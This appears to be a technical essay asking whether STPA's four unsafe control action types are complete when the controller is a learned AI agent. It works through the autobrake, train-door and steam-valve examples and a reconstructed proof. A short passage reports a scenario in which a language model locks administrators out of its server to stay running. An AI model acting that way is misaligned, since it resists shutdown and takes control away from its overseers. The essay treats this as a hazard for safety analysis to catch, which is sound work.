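# Are the four types of unsafe control action exhaustive for goal-directed learned controllers?

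## Unsafe control actions and the question of exhaustiveness

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use, ideally before building a system, to work out how it could cause harm and what its design must rule out. The method appeared in Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), and its manual is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018). Older techniques such as fault tree analysis trace accidents to failed parts, whereas STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen with or without a broken part. One of the Handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. Engineers could have expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, so the software registered them as a touchdown and shut down the descent engines 40 metres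 above the surface.

The method relies on a list of four types of unsafe control action. A controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, give one that causes a hazard, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue one for the wrong length of time. Leveson and Thomas call these four types "provably complete". Their examples are mostly brake computers, pilots and power plants, but researchers have since applied the method to AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) recommends it for systems that contain AI, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an AI coding agent used inside a frontier AI company. Nobody wrote down the rule by which such an agent chooses its commands, and the range of its possible actions has no obvious limit. Whether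 the four types are still complete for such a controller depends a good deal on what "complete" means.

### Losses, hazards and the control loop

An analysis starts from losses, which are anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death, a wrecked aircraft, a leak of sensitive information or a failed mission. In *Introduction to STPA*, Thomas (2020) counts unrelieved pain as a loss, alongside death and injury, for a pump that lets hospital patients dose their own painkiller.

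A hazard is a system state that, under worst-case environmental conditions, leads to a loss. Separating hazards from losses matters because designers control only some of the factors that determine whether people get hurt. A nuclear plant that releases radioactive material may harm nobody if the wind blows out to sea. Engineers cannot control the wind, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard. A hazard must also be a state that designers want to prevent altogether. An aircraft in flight could crash, but "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard because aircraft are meant to fly.

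Between the designers' intentions and the hazard stands a control loop, and most of STPA's vocabulary describes its parts:

- The **controller** makes decisions and issues commands to some process. It can be a person, a program, an organisation or an AI agent.
- A **control action** is a command that the controller can issue, as the analyst has listed it.
- The **process model** is what the controller believes about the process. For a machine, "believes" means no more than the values it has stored: landed or not landed, door open or shut.
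- The **control algorithm** picks a control action in light of the process model.
- **Feedback** is the information that flows back to the controller from whatever it controls.

Human controllers fit the same scheme. A pilot's process model is usually called a mental model, and the pilot's control algorithm consists of procedures, training and past experience. Control loops can also be layered. Air traffic control directs the flight crew, the crew directs the aircraft's automation, and the automation directs the brakes, so the crew is both a controller and a controlled process. The diagram of all these loops, called the control structure, shows who can send which commands to whom, without assuming that the commands are obeyed.

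The method has four steps. The analyst first identifies the losses and hazards and sets the system boundary, then models the control structure. In the third step, the analyst examines each control action for ways it could lead to a hazard, which are called unsafe control actions (UCAs). Finally, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which explain why a UCA would occur, or why a hazard would occur even though the command was safe.

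### The four types in an aircraft's autobrake

Leveson and Thomas define an unsafe control action (UCA) as a control action that leads to a hazard "in a particular context and worst-case environment". Withholding a command counts as well as giving one. Their running example is the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU), a computer in an aircraft's wheel brakes. Once the crew has armed its Autobrake function, Autobrake applies the brakes automatically when the aircraft lands or the crew abandons a takeoff. Its process model must therefore include whether the aircraft has landed and whether the crew has abandoned the takeoff. It gets this information from switches that sense weight on the wheels and from the angle of the throttle lever.

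The main hazard in the example is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground (H-4). Leveson and Thomas break it down into smaller ones, of which four matter for the autobrake:

- H-4.1: the aircraft decelerates too little on landing, in a rejected takeoff or while taxiing;
- H-4.2: uneven deceleration swings the aircraft toward other objects;
- H-4.3: the aircraft decelerates after V1, the decision speed in a takeoff;
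- H-4.6: the aircraft accelerates too little during takeoff.

Autobrake has a single command, Brake. The Handbook lists six UCAs for it, in a table that Leveson and Thomas mark as partial.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | UCA-1: Autobrake does not provide Brake during the landing roll, although the crew has armed the BSCU | H-4.1 |
| Provided | UCA-2: Autobrake provides Brake during a normal takeoff | H-4.3, H-4.6 |
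| Provided | UCA-5: Autobrake provides Brake during the landing roll, but with too little braking | H-4.1 |
| Provided | UCA-6: Autobrake provides Brake during the landing roll, but unevenly | H-4.1, H-4.2 |
| Wrong time or order | UCA-3: Autobrake provides Brake too late after touchdown | H-4.1 |
| Wrong duration | UCA-4: Autobrake stops providing Brake before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | H-4.1 |

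Half of the entries fall under "provided" because the BSCU specifies how much to brake as well as whether to brake, and a command of the right kind can still have the wrong amount or direction. Wrong duration applies only to commands that last over time. If the designers had split Brake into two momentary commands, Start Brake and Stop Brake, UCA-4 would become a Stop Brake command given too early and would move to the timing column, but the danger would be the same.

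Each UCA statement has five parts. In UCA-2 the source is the BSCU Autobrake, the type is "provides", the control action is Brake, the context is "during a normal takeoff", and the link to a hazard is H-4.3. (The Handbook is a little careless with the other link, which is H-4.6 in the table and H-4.5 in the running text.)

Whether a command is unsafe depends on its context. Brake, for example, can be safe or unsafe depending on what the aircraft is doing. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would never have included a command that was unsafe in every context. The context in a UCA has to be the true state of affairs. "Autobrake provides Brake during a normal takeoff" is a correct UCA, but "Autobrake provides Brake when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" is not, because the wrong belief is a cause of the unsafe command and belongs in the fourth step. The outcome can't replace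 the context either, as in "provides Brake, resulting in a collision", because that gives the engineers no condition to design against.

A UCA does not always lead to an accident. If Autobrake brakes early in the takeoff run, the pilots may notice, switch the BSCU off and carry on. The early braking is still listed as a UCA because STPA is a worst-case method, and this would be true even if the aircraft had a backup designed to catch the error. The analyst then inverts each UCA into a constraint on the controller, such as "Autobrake must not provide Brake during a normal takeoff."

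### Goal-directed learned controllers

A goal-directed learned controller is one whose behaviour comes from training rather than from a written rule, and which selects actions for their expected effect on some outcome. The coding agent that Carlucci and colleagues studied is a good example. Their control structure has three controllers: a safety and security oversight function, a company software engineer and the agent. The company's codebase is the controlled process. The agent receives commands from above and issues its own to the codebase, much as the BSCU sits between the flight crew and the brakes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) takes a similar approach to a tool that uses a large language model for hazard analysis. It treats the model as one controller among several and checks their commands against the four types. One hazard it identifies is a report being emailed while validation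 errors are still unresolved.

Every controller is goal-directed in a thin sense. Leveson lists having a goal among the four conditions for controlling a process, along with being able to act on the process, having a model of it and being able to observe it, and holding a set value counts as a goal. AI researchers usually mean more by the term. One definition, which Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) take from MacDermott and colleagues in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, starts from a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are. A decision is goal-directed toward that function to the extent that one can predict it well by assuming it optimises the function. By this measure, a mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze is much more goal-directed than one that wanders at random. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead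 defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities toward a goal it is given, and reports that most models are not fully goal-directed.

On either account, goal-directedness comes in degrees and is hard to measure. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that keeps missing a goal may lack the ability to reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that an objective measure exists. A mouse's path through a maze, for example, may be consistent with seeking this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. This dispute probably matters less than it seems to for the third step of STPA, because a UCA statement includes the command, the true context and the hazard, but not the controller's goal. Analysts consider the goal later, as a possible reason for the command.

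Such a controller differs from the autobrake most obviously in having no written control algorithm. Engineers specified when the autobrake should brake, and other engineers can read the specification and look for flaws. A large language model typically has billions of numerical weights, which Rajcic and Søgaard call "unfathomable to the engineer", so researchers train separate probes to find out what the weights encode. The lack of a readable algorithm does not by itself rule out using STPA, since nobody can read a pilot's control algorithm either.

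The range of outputs also differs. Autobrake controls whether to brake and how hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI by the wide variety of tasks it can perform, and a coding agent with access to a command line can write any instruction the machine will accept. An analyst can still list "run a command" as a control action, but that one entry covers both reading a file and deleting a database.

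Training also selects the behaviour, because developers reward results and whatever earned reward tends to persist, including strategies no developer had thought of. A new version of the model can then behave differently even though the control structure is unchanged. Carlucci and colleagues encountered this problem with a companion method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which assumes that technology varies little in how it performs. They had to override that assumption for AI agents, whereas STPA needed little adaptation.

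An instrumental subgoal, such as gaining access, acquiring resources or staying in operation, is something an agent pursues because it helps with many other goals. In a scenario that Rajcic and Søgaard mention, a language model blocks administrators from its server, which would keep the model running whatever its final goal was.

### Three senses of "exhaustive"

In 2011, Leveson made the modest claim that STPA's guidance gives "some assurance of completeness in the analysis", which concerns what an analyst will find. The later phrase, "provably complete", is much stronger and concerns the categories into which those findings are sorted.

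*Exhaustive as labels* means that every unsafe control action fits at least one of the four types. For example, UCA-6, the uneven braking, goes under "provided" because Autobrake does provide the command, even though the table has no column for "wrong direction". A hazardous command or omission that fits none of the four types would refute exhaustiveness in this sense.

*Exhaustive of hazards* means that every hazard arises through some unsafe control action. Suppose Autobrake sends the Brake command promptly at touchdown, but the actuator that applies the brakes fails. The aircraft does not slow down (hazard H-4.1), even though the command was correct and on time. Leveson and Thomas do not count such cases as UCAs and leave them to the fourth step.

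The types are *exhaustive as a search* if an analyst who works through them for every listed command finds every unsafe control action. The six autobrake examples show how an analyst can miss one. Autobrake is supposed to brake in a rejected takeoff, and H-4.1 covers that case, but none of the six mentions it. The omission does no harm in a partial table, but an analyst who never thought of rejected takeoffs would leave the same gap in a finished analysis, even though the missing entry fits "not provided". Context tables, which have a row for each combination of conditions, are meant to make such gaps rarer. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly have drawn a different control structure and reached a different set of hazards.

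The answers can differ. If some unsafe control action fitted none of the types, an analyst who worked only through the types could miss it, so a gap in the labels would also weaken the search. But the search can miss unsafe control actions even if the labels cover them all, just as a librarian can be certain that every book was printed either before 1900 or since without knowing how many are still in the cellar. Neither answer settles whether hazards can arise when every command was safe, as with the failed actuator.

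## Why the four types are said to be complete

In the Handbook, Leveson and Thomas answer the question of whether analysts ever need another category in one sentence, saying that the four are "provably complete—there is no other category of unsafe control action". They neither give nor cite a proof. The omission is less surprising given that their preface sends readers elsewhere for the theory and deliberately leaves out references, but readers who want to know what is provable have to piece it together from older work.

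Leveson and Thomas divide "provided" into three subcategories for an analyst to check: contexts in which the command is never safe, contexts in which it is unsafe because the commanded amount is too small or too large, and contexts in which it is unsafe because of its direction. Amount and direction matter only for commands that have a parameter, as in the autobrake's weak and uneven braking (UCA-5 and UCA-6).

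The subcategories are not complete, and Leveson and Thomas do not say that they are. For example, a controller might send the right instruction to the wrong recipient. The instruction is neither too much nor too little, and "wrong direction" covers it only if "direction" is stretched to mean the recipient. The instruction still counts as "provided", so it is not a counterexample to the four types, but an analyst who used the subcategories as a checklist would not be prompted to look for this error.

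### Two types underneath the four

The closest thing to a formal basis for the claim is in Thomas's doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2013), which Leveson supervised. Thomas and Leveson had already complained in *Generating Formal Model-Based Safety Requirements for Complex, Software- and Human-Intensive Systems* (2012) that people applied STPA without rigorous procedures. Both works aim to give the method a mathematical structure.

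Thomas defines an unsafe control action as four items, (SC, T, CA, Co), which are the source controller, the type, the control action and the context. The context is a combination of conditions such as "train motion is stopped". His example is a train door controller that gives the open-door command while the train is moving. The definition also includes nine properties. Most are formal consistency rules, such as that the controller must be able to issue the command and that a context may not give the same variable two values. The last property is the substantive one, and it requires that the combination be able to cause a hazard.

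T can take only two values, Provided and Not Provided. These are exhaustive for a single listed command at a single moment, because the controller either gives the command or does not. The claim of completeness therefore rests on logic rather than on accident reports, and an accident could refute it only if the harm came by some route other than a listed command. Thomas also allows an extra item for the destination when a controller can send the same command to several recipients, which covers commands sent to the wrong recipient.

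In this scheme, timing is part of the context. "The robotic arm captures the space vehicle too early" becomes "the arm captures the vehicle while its thrusters are on", and "the pilot executes the passing manoeuvre too late" becomes "the pilot executes it after the clearance has expired". Thomas prefers the longer versions as a basis for requirements, because an engineer learns very little from "must not capture too early" but can find several ways to stop the arm from capturing a vehicle while its thrusters are on.

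He still keeps "too early" and "too late" as separate columns in his tables, though he notes that some other techniques fold them into omission and commission. In his experience, for which he gives no figures, analysts consider more kinds of unsafe control and find more causes of accidents when the timing classes are explicit. The list therefore has four types because that helps people search, although two are enough for the logical argument.

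### Two changes to the list

The list has changed, although it is said to be provably complete. Early, exploratory uses of STPA left out "applied too long". According to Thomas, it was added in 2011, after his systematic procedure found unsafe control actions that earlier analyses had missed. The procedure works through combinations of conditions for each command and treats stopping as a separate command. The train door controller therefore has four commands: open doors, stop opening doors, close doors and stop closing doors. A door motor that runs for too long is then a case of "stop closing doors" not being provided when it was needed.

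Under the two-type definition, the pre-2011 list already covered commands that continue past the safe point, because the controller is still giving them in a context where it should not. Analysts nevertheless missed such cases. Someone could have correctly defended that list as complete, using the same argument about giving and withholding commands, and still have overlooked them. The episode is therefore evidence about whether analysts' searches are exhaustive, and it suggests that a list's wording affects what people find even where it does not change what the list covers.

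The other change narrowed the "not provided" type. In 2013, Thomas described it as a control action required for safety that "is not provided or is not followed". The Handbook drops "or is not followed" and leaves unexecuted commands to the fourth step. Thomas's formal definition could not represent such cases even in 2013, because T records only whether the controller issued the command.

Under the older wording, the four types would have covered even a Brake command that the controller gave promptly but a failed actuator never carried out. The change restricted the claim about labels to what controllers do, which made it easier to prove, but the types now account for fewer of the hazards.

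### A reconstruction of the proof

The two-type definition shows that every command is either given or withheld, but not that some particular command or omission is to blame when a system ends up in a hazard. The following argument for that second claim is a reconstruction, not a quotation from the thesis or the Handbook. It uses a safety game, a standard tool from control theory and computer science. One player, the controller, has to keep a system out of a set of bad states forever, and the other player represents everything the controller does not decide.

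Let S be the set of states the system can be in and H the hazardous ones. At each step the controller makes a choice u, which is the set of listed commands it gives at that step, with their parameters filled in. The set may be empty. The environment (wind, traffic, other people) then contributes some event e, and the system moves to a new state f(s, u, e). Let W be the largest set of states from which the controller can avoid the hazard whatever the environment does. In symbols:

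W = νX. { s ∈ S \ H : there is a u such that for every e, f(s, u, e) ∈ X }

The ν means "greatest fixed point", the largest set X that equals the expression on the right. If the number of states is finite, we can compute it by starting with all the states that are not hazardous and removing every state from which no choice is guaranteed to keep the system among those that remain. We repeat the removal until no more states are removed, and the remaining states form W.

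In a toy version of the landing roll, an aircraft has speed v and d units of runway left. At each step Autobrake either gives Brake, which lowers the speed by 1, or withholds it, and the aircraft then rolls forward by its current speed. The hazard is running out of runway (d < 0). The environment does nothing, so there is no wind or ice. At speed 4, the first round of striking out removes every state with fewer than 3 units left, because the aircraft will roll 3 units even if it brakes at once. The second round raises the minimum to 5 and the third raises it to 6, where it stays. W therefore contains the speed-4 states with at least 6 units left, since the aircraft covers 3 + 2 + 1 units if it brakes at every step.

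Any run that starts in W and ends in a hazard must leave W at some step, because W contains no hazardous states. Let s be the state just before the run first leaves W. Since s is in W, the controller had at least one safe choice there, meaning one that would have kept the system in W whatever the environment did. Its actual choice gave no such guarantee, so it differs from the safe choice. Each choice is only a set of listed commands, so the controller either gave a command that the safe choice leaves out or withheld one that the safe choice includes. Those are Thomas's two types, with s as the context.

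The definition of an unsafe control action also requires that it lead to a hazard in a worst-case environment, and this condition holds. Every state outside W is either already hazardous or dropped out in some round. If it dropped out, then for each choice the controller might make, some event leads to a hazard or to a state that dropped out earlier. Therefore, whatever the controller does from then on, some series of events leads to a hazard in a finite number of steps.

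Timing and duration are therefore special cases. Suppose the toy aircraft touches down at speed 4 with 10 units of runway. Autobrake withholds Brake at step one, and the aircraft rolls to 6 units, just inside W. Autobrake withholds Brake again at step two, leaving 2 units, which puts the run outside W. Braking from step three onwards slows the aircraft to speed 3, and it overruns the runway by one unit. An analyst would write "Brake provided too late", but the proof puts the unsafe control action at step two, where Autobrake did not provide Brake at speed 4 with 6 units left.

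"Stopped too soon" works the same way. If Autobrake brakes at step one and then lets go, the aircraft has speed 3 and 7 units left, then 4 units, then 1. Stopping from speed 3 takes 3 units, so the run leaves W on the second step without braking, and the label is again "not provided". A command given too early or applied too long is given in a state where every safe choice withholds it. For commands in the wrong order, the state has to include which commands the controller has already given, and the Handbook allows previous actions as part of a context. A wrong amount can be handled by counting each level of braking as a separate command. Weak braking then means that the controller gave a command it should have withheld and withheld one it should have given.

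Controllers with several commands complicate the analysis. Suppose a plant's pump and valve must start together, and starting either one alone is as bad as starting neither. If the controller starts neither, correcting only one omission would not help. Both omissions fit "not provided", so that label still applies, but the combination is what makes them unsafe, and an analyst who checks the commands one at a time may miss it.

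### What the proof takes for granted

The argument assumes that the controller influences the system only through its listed commands. In the formula, u is the controller's only contribution. If the controller can change the state in some other way, a run can leave W even if every listed command was right. This assumption is mild for Autobrake, which has a single command, but much larger for an agent that can write code.

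The argument also assumes that the context is the full state. The next state depends only on s, u and e, so s has to include everything about the past that still matters, including commands given long ago. But analysts work with a handful of variables. If a safe state and an unsafe state have the same values for those variables, a command can be fine in one and harmful in the other, and analysts can't distinguish the two cases with a statement of the form "provided in this context". This problem is worst when harm builds up over many steps.

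The state in the proof is the true state, as it is in a properly written UCA, so the argument does not depend on the controller's beliefs. It therefore establishes only that a safe choice existed when the run left W, not that the controller could have identified that choice from the feedback it had.

Finally, a safe choice has to exist at the start. If the toy aircraft touches down at speed 4 with only 5 units of runway, it overruns even if Autobrake brakes immediately and continuously. No unsafe control action by Autobrake explains the accident, so the analyst has to look at an earlier decision by someone else, probably the decision to land. Thomas's formal scheme includes a similar case, in which giving a command and withholding it are both hazardous in the same context, so no requirement on the controller can rule out both. He calls this a conflict, or a design flaw if both lead to the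 same hazard, and refers it to the designers.

How often this last premise holds depends on what the environment is allowed to do. If "worst-case" included brakes that could fail at any moment, hardly any state with a moving aircraft would belong to W, and no choice would count as safe. So analysts have to limit what the environment can do, and the Handbook's definition leaves that limit to their judgement. They also have to decide how to model other controllers. If the flight crew is modelled in the game as a reliable partner who will brake by hand when needed, an omission by Autobrake may not take the system out of W. Leveson and Thomas would still list the omission as a UCA. To match their method, analysts have to count the crew as part of the environment and assume some minimum of good conduct, because pilots could otherwise do a great deal of damage.

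### The types in temporal logic

The proof treats a command's timing as the step on which it falls. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (Petzold and von Hanxleden, 2024) makes this precise by translating each type into linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of steps, so that software can check a design against the results of an STPA analysis. It counts six types where the Handbook has four, because it separates too early from too late and stopped too soon from applied too long.

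In the table below, c means that the context holds, and a means that the controller is sending the command. G means "at every step", X means "at the next step" and F means "now or at some later step". The expression a R c means that c must hold up to and including the step at which a occurs. For "provided", c is a context in which the command is hazardous. For the other types, c is a context that calls for the command.

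| Type | A run avoids it if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Provided | G(c → ¬a) | The command never goes out while c holds |
| Not provided | G((¬c ∧ X c) → X((a R c) ∧ F a)) | Each time c begins, the command goes out at least once before c ends |
| Too late | G(¬c → X(c → a)) | The command goes out at the very step at which c begins |
| Too early | G((¬c ∧ X c) → ¬a) | The command is not going out at the step just before c begins |
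| Applied too long | G((c ∧ a) → X(¬c → ¬a)) | A command sent during c ends when c ends |
| Stopped too soon | G((c ∧ a) → X(¬a → ¬c)) | A command sent during c does not end before c does |

(The formulas for "not provided" and "too late" each need an extra clause for runs in which c holds from the start.)

Petzold and von Hanxleden had the most trouble with "not provided", because it has two readings. It could mean that the controller must send the command at every step while the context holds, written G(c → a), or that it must send it at least once during that time. They point out that the first reading already rules out commands that come too late or stop too soon, so they chose the second, weaker reading to keep the types distinct.

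The strict reading is the one that corresponds to Thomas's two types. Under this reading, the "too late" formula requires the controller to send the command as soon as c begins, and the "stopped too soon" formula requires it to continue until c ends. Together they amount to G(c → a). Likewise, G(¬c → ¬a), which is the "provided" formula applied to the opposite context, rules out both "too early" and "applied too long". So two formulas, one about giving the command and one about withholding it, cover all six rows of the table. The timing formulas cannot replace "provided", however, because a command given in a run where c never holds violates neither the "too early" formula nor the "applied too long" formula.

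Abdulkhaleq and colleagues had earlier translated the same phrases into different formulas. Petzold and von Hanxleden object that the earlier formula for "too late" rejects even a run in which the context holds and the controller sends the command at every step. The differences between the two translations suggest that the Handbook words the types too loosely for anyone to prove anything about them without first choosing an interpretation.

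They then generate a model of a safe controller from the formulas, using adaptive cruise control as their example, and prove that the model can never violate any of the formulas except possibly those for "too early". The formula for "too early" makes the present command depend on whether the context will hold at the next step, which a controller can't observe. Thomas's rewording avoids this problem in some cases. "While the thrusters are on" describes the present, so it turns "too early" into an ordinary case of "provided", whose formula the generated model can satisfy. This works only if the present state contains some sign that the time has not yet come, which means the context has to be the full state.

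The types overlap, so calling them complete does not mean they are mutually exclusive. Leveson and Thomas rely on this overlap. They mark the duration column as not applicable for the crew's command to power off the brake computer, because the command is momentary. If the computer stays off for too long, the analysis will catch that under the Power On command, as not provided or provided too late. Recording the same danger twice does no harm beyond the extra time it takes. But analysts can learn little about a system from the number of UCAs in each column, because that number depends largely on how they divided up the commands.

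### Older lists of failures

Engineers had sorted misbehaviour into short lists long before STPA. In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method from the process industries, a team uses guide words to ask what would happen if each flow in a plant design deviated. The usual words are no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than, and many versions add early, late, before and after. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, adapted the method to software under the name SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). He began with six classes of failure in the information that passes between parts of a program: omission, commission, early, late, coarse value errors, which the recipient can detect, and subtle value errors, which it can't.

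Specialists in dependable computing use a more abstract scheme, in which a service can fail in its content, its timing or both. When both are wrong, the service has either halted, with complete silence as an extreme case, or become erratic. This scheme is exhaustive for much the same reason as Thomas's two types, since content and timing can each only be right or wrong. The lists match up roughly as follows.

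| STPA type | HAZOP guide words | SHARD classes | Service failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | No, part of | Omission | Silence |
| Provided | More, less, reverse, as well as, other than | Commission, coarse value, subtle value | Wrong content, erratic service |
| Wrong time or order | Early, late, before, after | Early, late | Wrong timing |
| Wrong duration | More or less, applied to time | No separate class | Wrong timing, which includes duration |

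These categories also overlap. Pumfrey describes a hierarchy by Ezhilchelvan and Shrivastava in which an omission is a special case of both a timing failure (the delivery is infinitely late) and a value failure (the delivered value is null). A scheme by Bondavalli and Simoncini lists "omission" and "infinitely late" separately, which Pumfrey thinks is redundant.

"Other than" is the HAZOP guide word with no real equivalent in STPA. It means that something completely different happened from what the designers intended. An STPA analyst would split such an event in two: the intended command was not provided, and another command was provided. If the other command is not on the list of control actions, the analyst records only the omission, whereas a HAZOP team using "other than" still has to ask what happened instead. The guide word doesn't help the team answer that question, but the question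 may be useful for a controller with a very wide range of outputs.

STPA has an advantage over the older lists because they classify departures from intended or correct behaviour, and so need a specification. Pumfrey notes that Ezhilchelvan and Shrivastava leave normal behaviour out of their hierarchy, which is reasonable for a classification of failures, but that a safety analysis must consider normal behaviour too. An STPA analyst compares commands with hazards, and can therefore list a command as unsafe even if it followed its specification, as the Mars Polar Lander's engine shutdown did. This makes the four types easier to apply to a learned controller, for which nobody wrote a specification of every command.

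Pumfrey first tried to foresee every deviation with a large set of tightly defined guide words. It had separate entries for each combination of data type and communication method, such as "stuck at 0" for a true-or-false signal or "old data" for a shared store. Analysts in the early case studies kept thinking of important deviations that did not fit, so he went back to a smaller and more general set. Broad categories are easy to make complete because each one is so general, but they lack the specific prompts that might remind an analyst of a particular deviation.

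He also warns that guide words invite complacency, imagining an analyst who says "we've done all the guide words so we must have thought of everything". One of his trials shows that such confidence can be premature. Five people spent two days on an avionics system for which others had already completed a hazard analysis using different methods. They covered only seven data flows, but confirmed a hazard that the earlier analysis did not contain.

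## How context tables generate unsafe control actions

The four types do not specify which contexts to consider, so an analyst can list normal takeoffs and forget rejected ones. Thomas considers finding the contexts harder than identifying the controllers and their commands, which already appear in the control structure, but hazardous contexts do not. With a context table, the analyst has to judge every combination of conditions, including those that would not otherwise come to mind.

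### From hazards to contexts

The analyst first draws the table's variables from the wording of the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system, so its description mentions the conditions that matter. One of Thomas's examples is a proton therapy machine, which must not irradiate prohibited areas of the patient. That hazard yields two variables, the area the machine is about to irradiate and the areas it must avoid. The analyst can then break these down. The irradiated area depends on the beam and on the patient's position, which depends on where the treatment table is and how the patient lies on it. The resulting tree, called a process model hierarchy, lets engineers trace each detailed variable back to a hazard.

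The train door controller has three hazards:

- H-1: the doors close on a person in the doorway;
- H-2: the doors open while the train is moving or is not in a station;
- H-3: passengers or staff cannot get out during an emergency.

These give four variables: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency that requires evacuation, whether the train is aligned with a platform, and whether someone is in the doorway. The analyst then lists the values each variable can take. The values can be coarse, but they must cover every possibility. A door, for instance, needs the value "partly open" as well as "open" and "closed".

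The next steps are mechanical. The engineers choose one value for each variable to form a context, such as "stopped, no emergency, not aligned, doorway clear". They pair each context with each command, once as provided and once as not provided, and mark the pairings that would lead to a hazard. If a command is safe in some context, they also consider whether giving it too early or too late there would be hazardous.

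Thomas uses separate tables for giving the open-door command and for withholding it. The table below combines them. "Either" means the value does not affect his marks, and the fifth column gives the number of contexts each row covers.

| Train | Emergency | Aligned with platform | Person in doorway | Contexts | Giving Open | Withholding Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Either | Either | 4 | Hazardous | Safe |
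| Moving | Yes | Either | Either | 4 | Hazardous | Safe |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | Either | 4 | Hazardous only if too late | Hazardous |
| Stopped | No | No | No | 1 | Hazardous | Safe |
| Stopped | No | No | Yes | 1 | Hazardous | Safe |
| Stopped | No | Yes | No | 1 | Safe | Safe |
| Stopped | No | Yes | Yes | 1 | Safe | Hazardous |

"Safe" means only that none of the three hazards follows. Doors that stay shut at a platform will annoy passengers, but inconvenience is not one of the hazards.

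Thomas condenses the marks into six unsafe control actions (UCAs). Giving Open is unsafe if the train is moving during an emergency, moving with no emergency, or stopped away from a platform with no emergency. Withholding Open is unsafe if the train is stopped during an emergency, or if it is at a platform and someone is in the doorway. The sixth UCA is giving Open too late, more than X seconds after the train stops in an emergency.

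Earlier in the thesis, he goes through the four types for the same doors without a context table. That informal list includes opening the doors "while train is not aligned at a platform", with no exception for emergencies. A requirement based on this entry would trap passengers on a burning train that had stopped between stations. The context table avoids this mistake because "emergency" is a column, so the analyst has to consider that case separately. Context tables can therefore correct contexts that are too broad as well as reveal missing ones.

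### From marks to requirements

To let software process the tables, Thomas writes the marks as functions. HP(H, SC, CA, Co) is true if hazard H results when controller SC provides command CA in context Co. HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) is true if H results when the controller does not provide the command. A third function, R(SC, CA, Co), describes the behaviour that engineers should require, and is true in the contexts where the controller must give the command. Two rules connect them, for all hazards, controllers, commands and contexts:

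HP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ ¬R(SC, CA, Co)

HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ R(SC, CA, Co)

The controller must not give a command where giving it is hazardous, and must give it where withholding it is hazardous. So the doors must stay shut on a moving train and must open on a stopped train in an emergency. Neither rule covers a train stopped at a platform with no emergency and a clear doorway. A further function, FP, covers such cases by marking the contexts in which the system needs the command to do its job, which here is letting passengers on and off.

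No R can satisfy both rules if giving and withholding a command are both hazardous, but software can find these conflicts by testing, for every pair of hazards H1 and H2, whether

HP(H1, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ ¬HNP(H2, SC, CA, Co)

The result of the formal check depends on how strictly the engineers marked the table. If there is a fire on a moving train, opening the doors leads to H-2 and keeping them shut leads to H-3, at least if one reads H-3 literally. Thomas calls this a conflict and suggests letting passengers move to other cars while the train brakes. But his table for withholding Open covers all eight moving-train contexts with one row, marked "not hazardous". The formal check would therefore find no conflict in his printed tables, presumably because he had already settled it when he filled in that row. To get the full benefit of the check, engineers have to mark each hazard literally and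 decide between hazards afterwards.

The check was more revealing in a nuclear power plant. The main steam isolation valve can shut off a steam generator from the rest of the secondary cooling system. Closing the valve contains a leak but also removes some of the reactor's normal cooling. Thomas used four variables with two values each: whether a steam generator tube has ruptured, whether the feedwater pipe leaks, whether the main steam line leaks, and whether other systems provide adequate cooling. This gives 16 rows. In the seven rows that combine at least one leak or rupture with inadequate cooling, closing the valve and leaving it open are both hazardous.

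After talking to nuclear engineers and regulators, he reported that earlier safety analyses may not have considered these seven cases for this valve. The provisional advice was to leave the valve open if a ruptured tube was the only problem and to close it in the other six cases. Existing controllers ignored the state of the other cooling systems and might close the valve after any rupture. This is a good argument for checking every combination, but it is only one example, and nobody had analysts study the same plant without a table for comparison.

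### Counting the candidates

Suppose a controller has m commands and n variables, and the variables have k₁, k₂, …, kₙ values. The number of candidates is

N = 2 × m × k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ

The factor of 2 counts the two types. The train door controller has four commands and four two-valued variables, which makes 2 × 4 × 16 = 128 candidates. The open command accounts for 32 of them, and 15 of those are hazardous by the marks above. The steam valve table yields 32 candidates for each controller that can order the valve to close, before accounting for timing.

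Every additional two-valued variable doubles the total, so 20 of them would produce more than two million candidates for a single command. Thomas also sketches a detailed version of the door table that replaces the four variables with ten two-valued sensor readings. It has 1,024 contexts, and he accepts that engineers can't reasonably be expected to read it. Instead, they mark the small table and define each of its variables in terms of the sensors, and software produces the large table and simplifies it. This saves a lot of work, but the software adds no new judgements about what is hazardous. A condition the engineers left out of the small table will also be missing from the large one, unless it is part of the definition of a variable they included.

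### Whether the list contains every unsafe control action

The software needs five inputs: the hazards, the controllers, each controller's commands, the variables and their values. Thomas says the list it generates is "a superset of the actual hazardous control actions". The engineering team therefore only has to remove the harmless candidates, which he calls "a trimming exercise".

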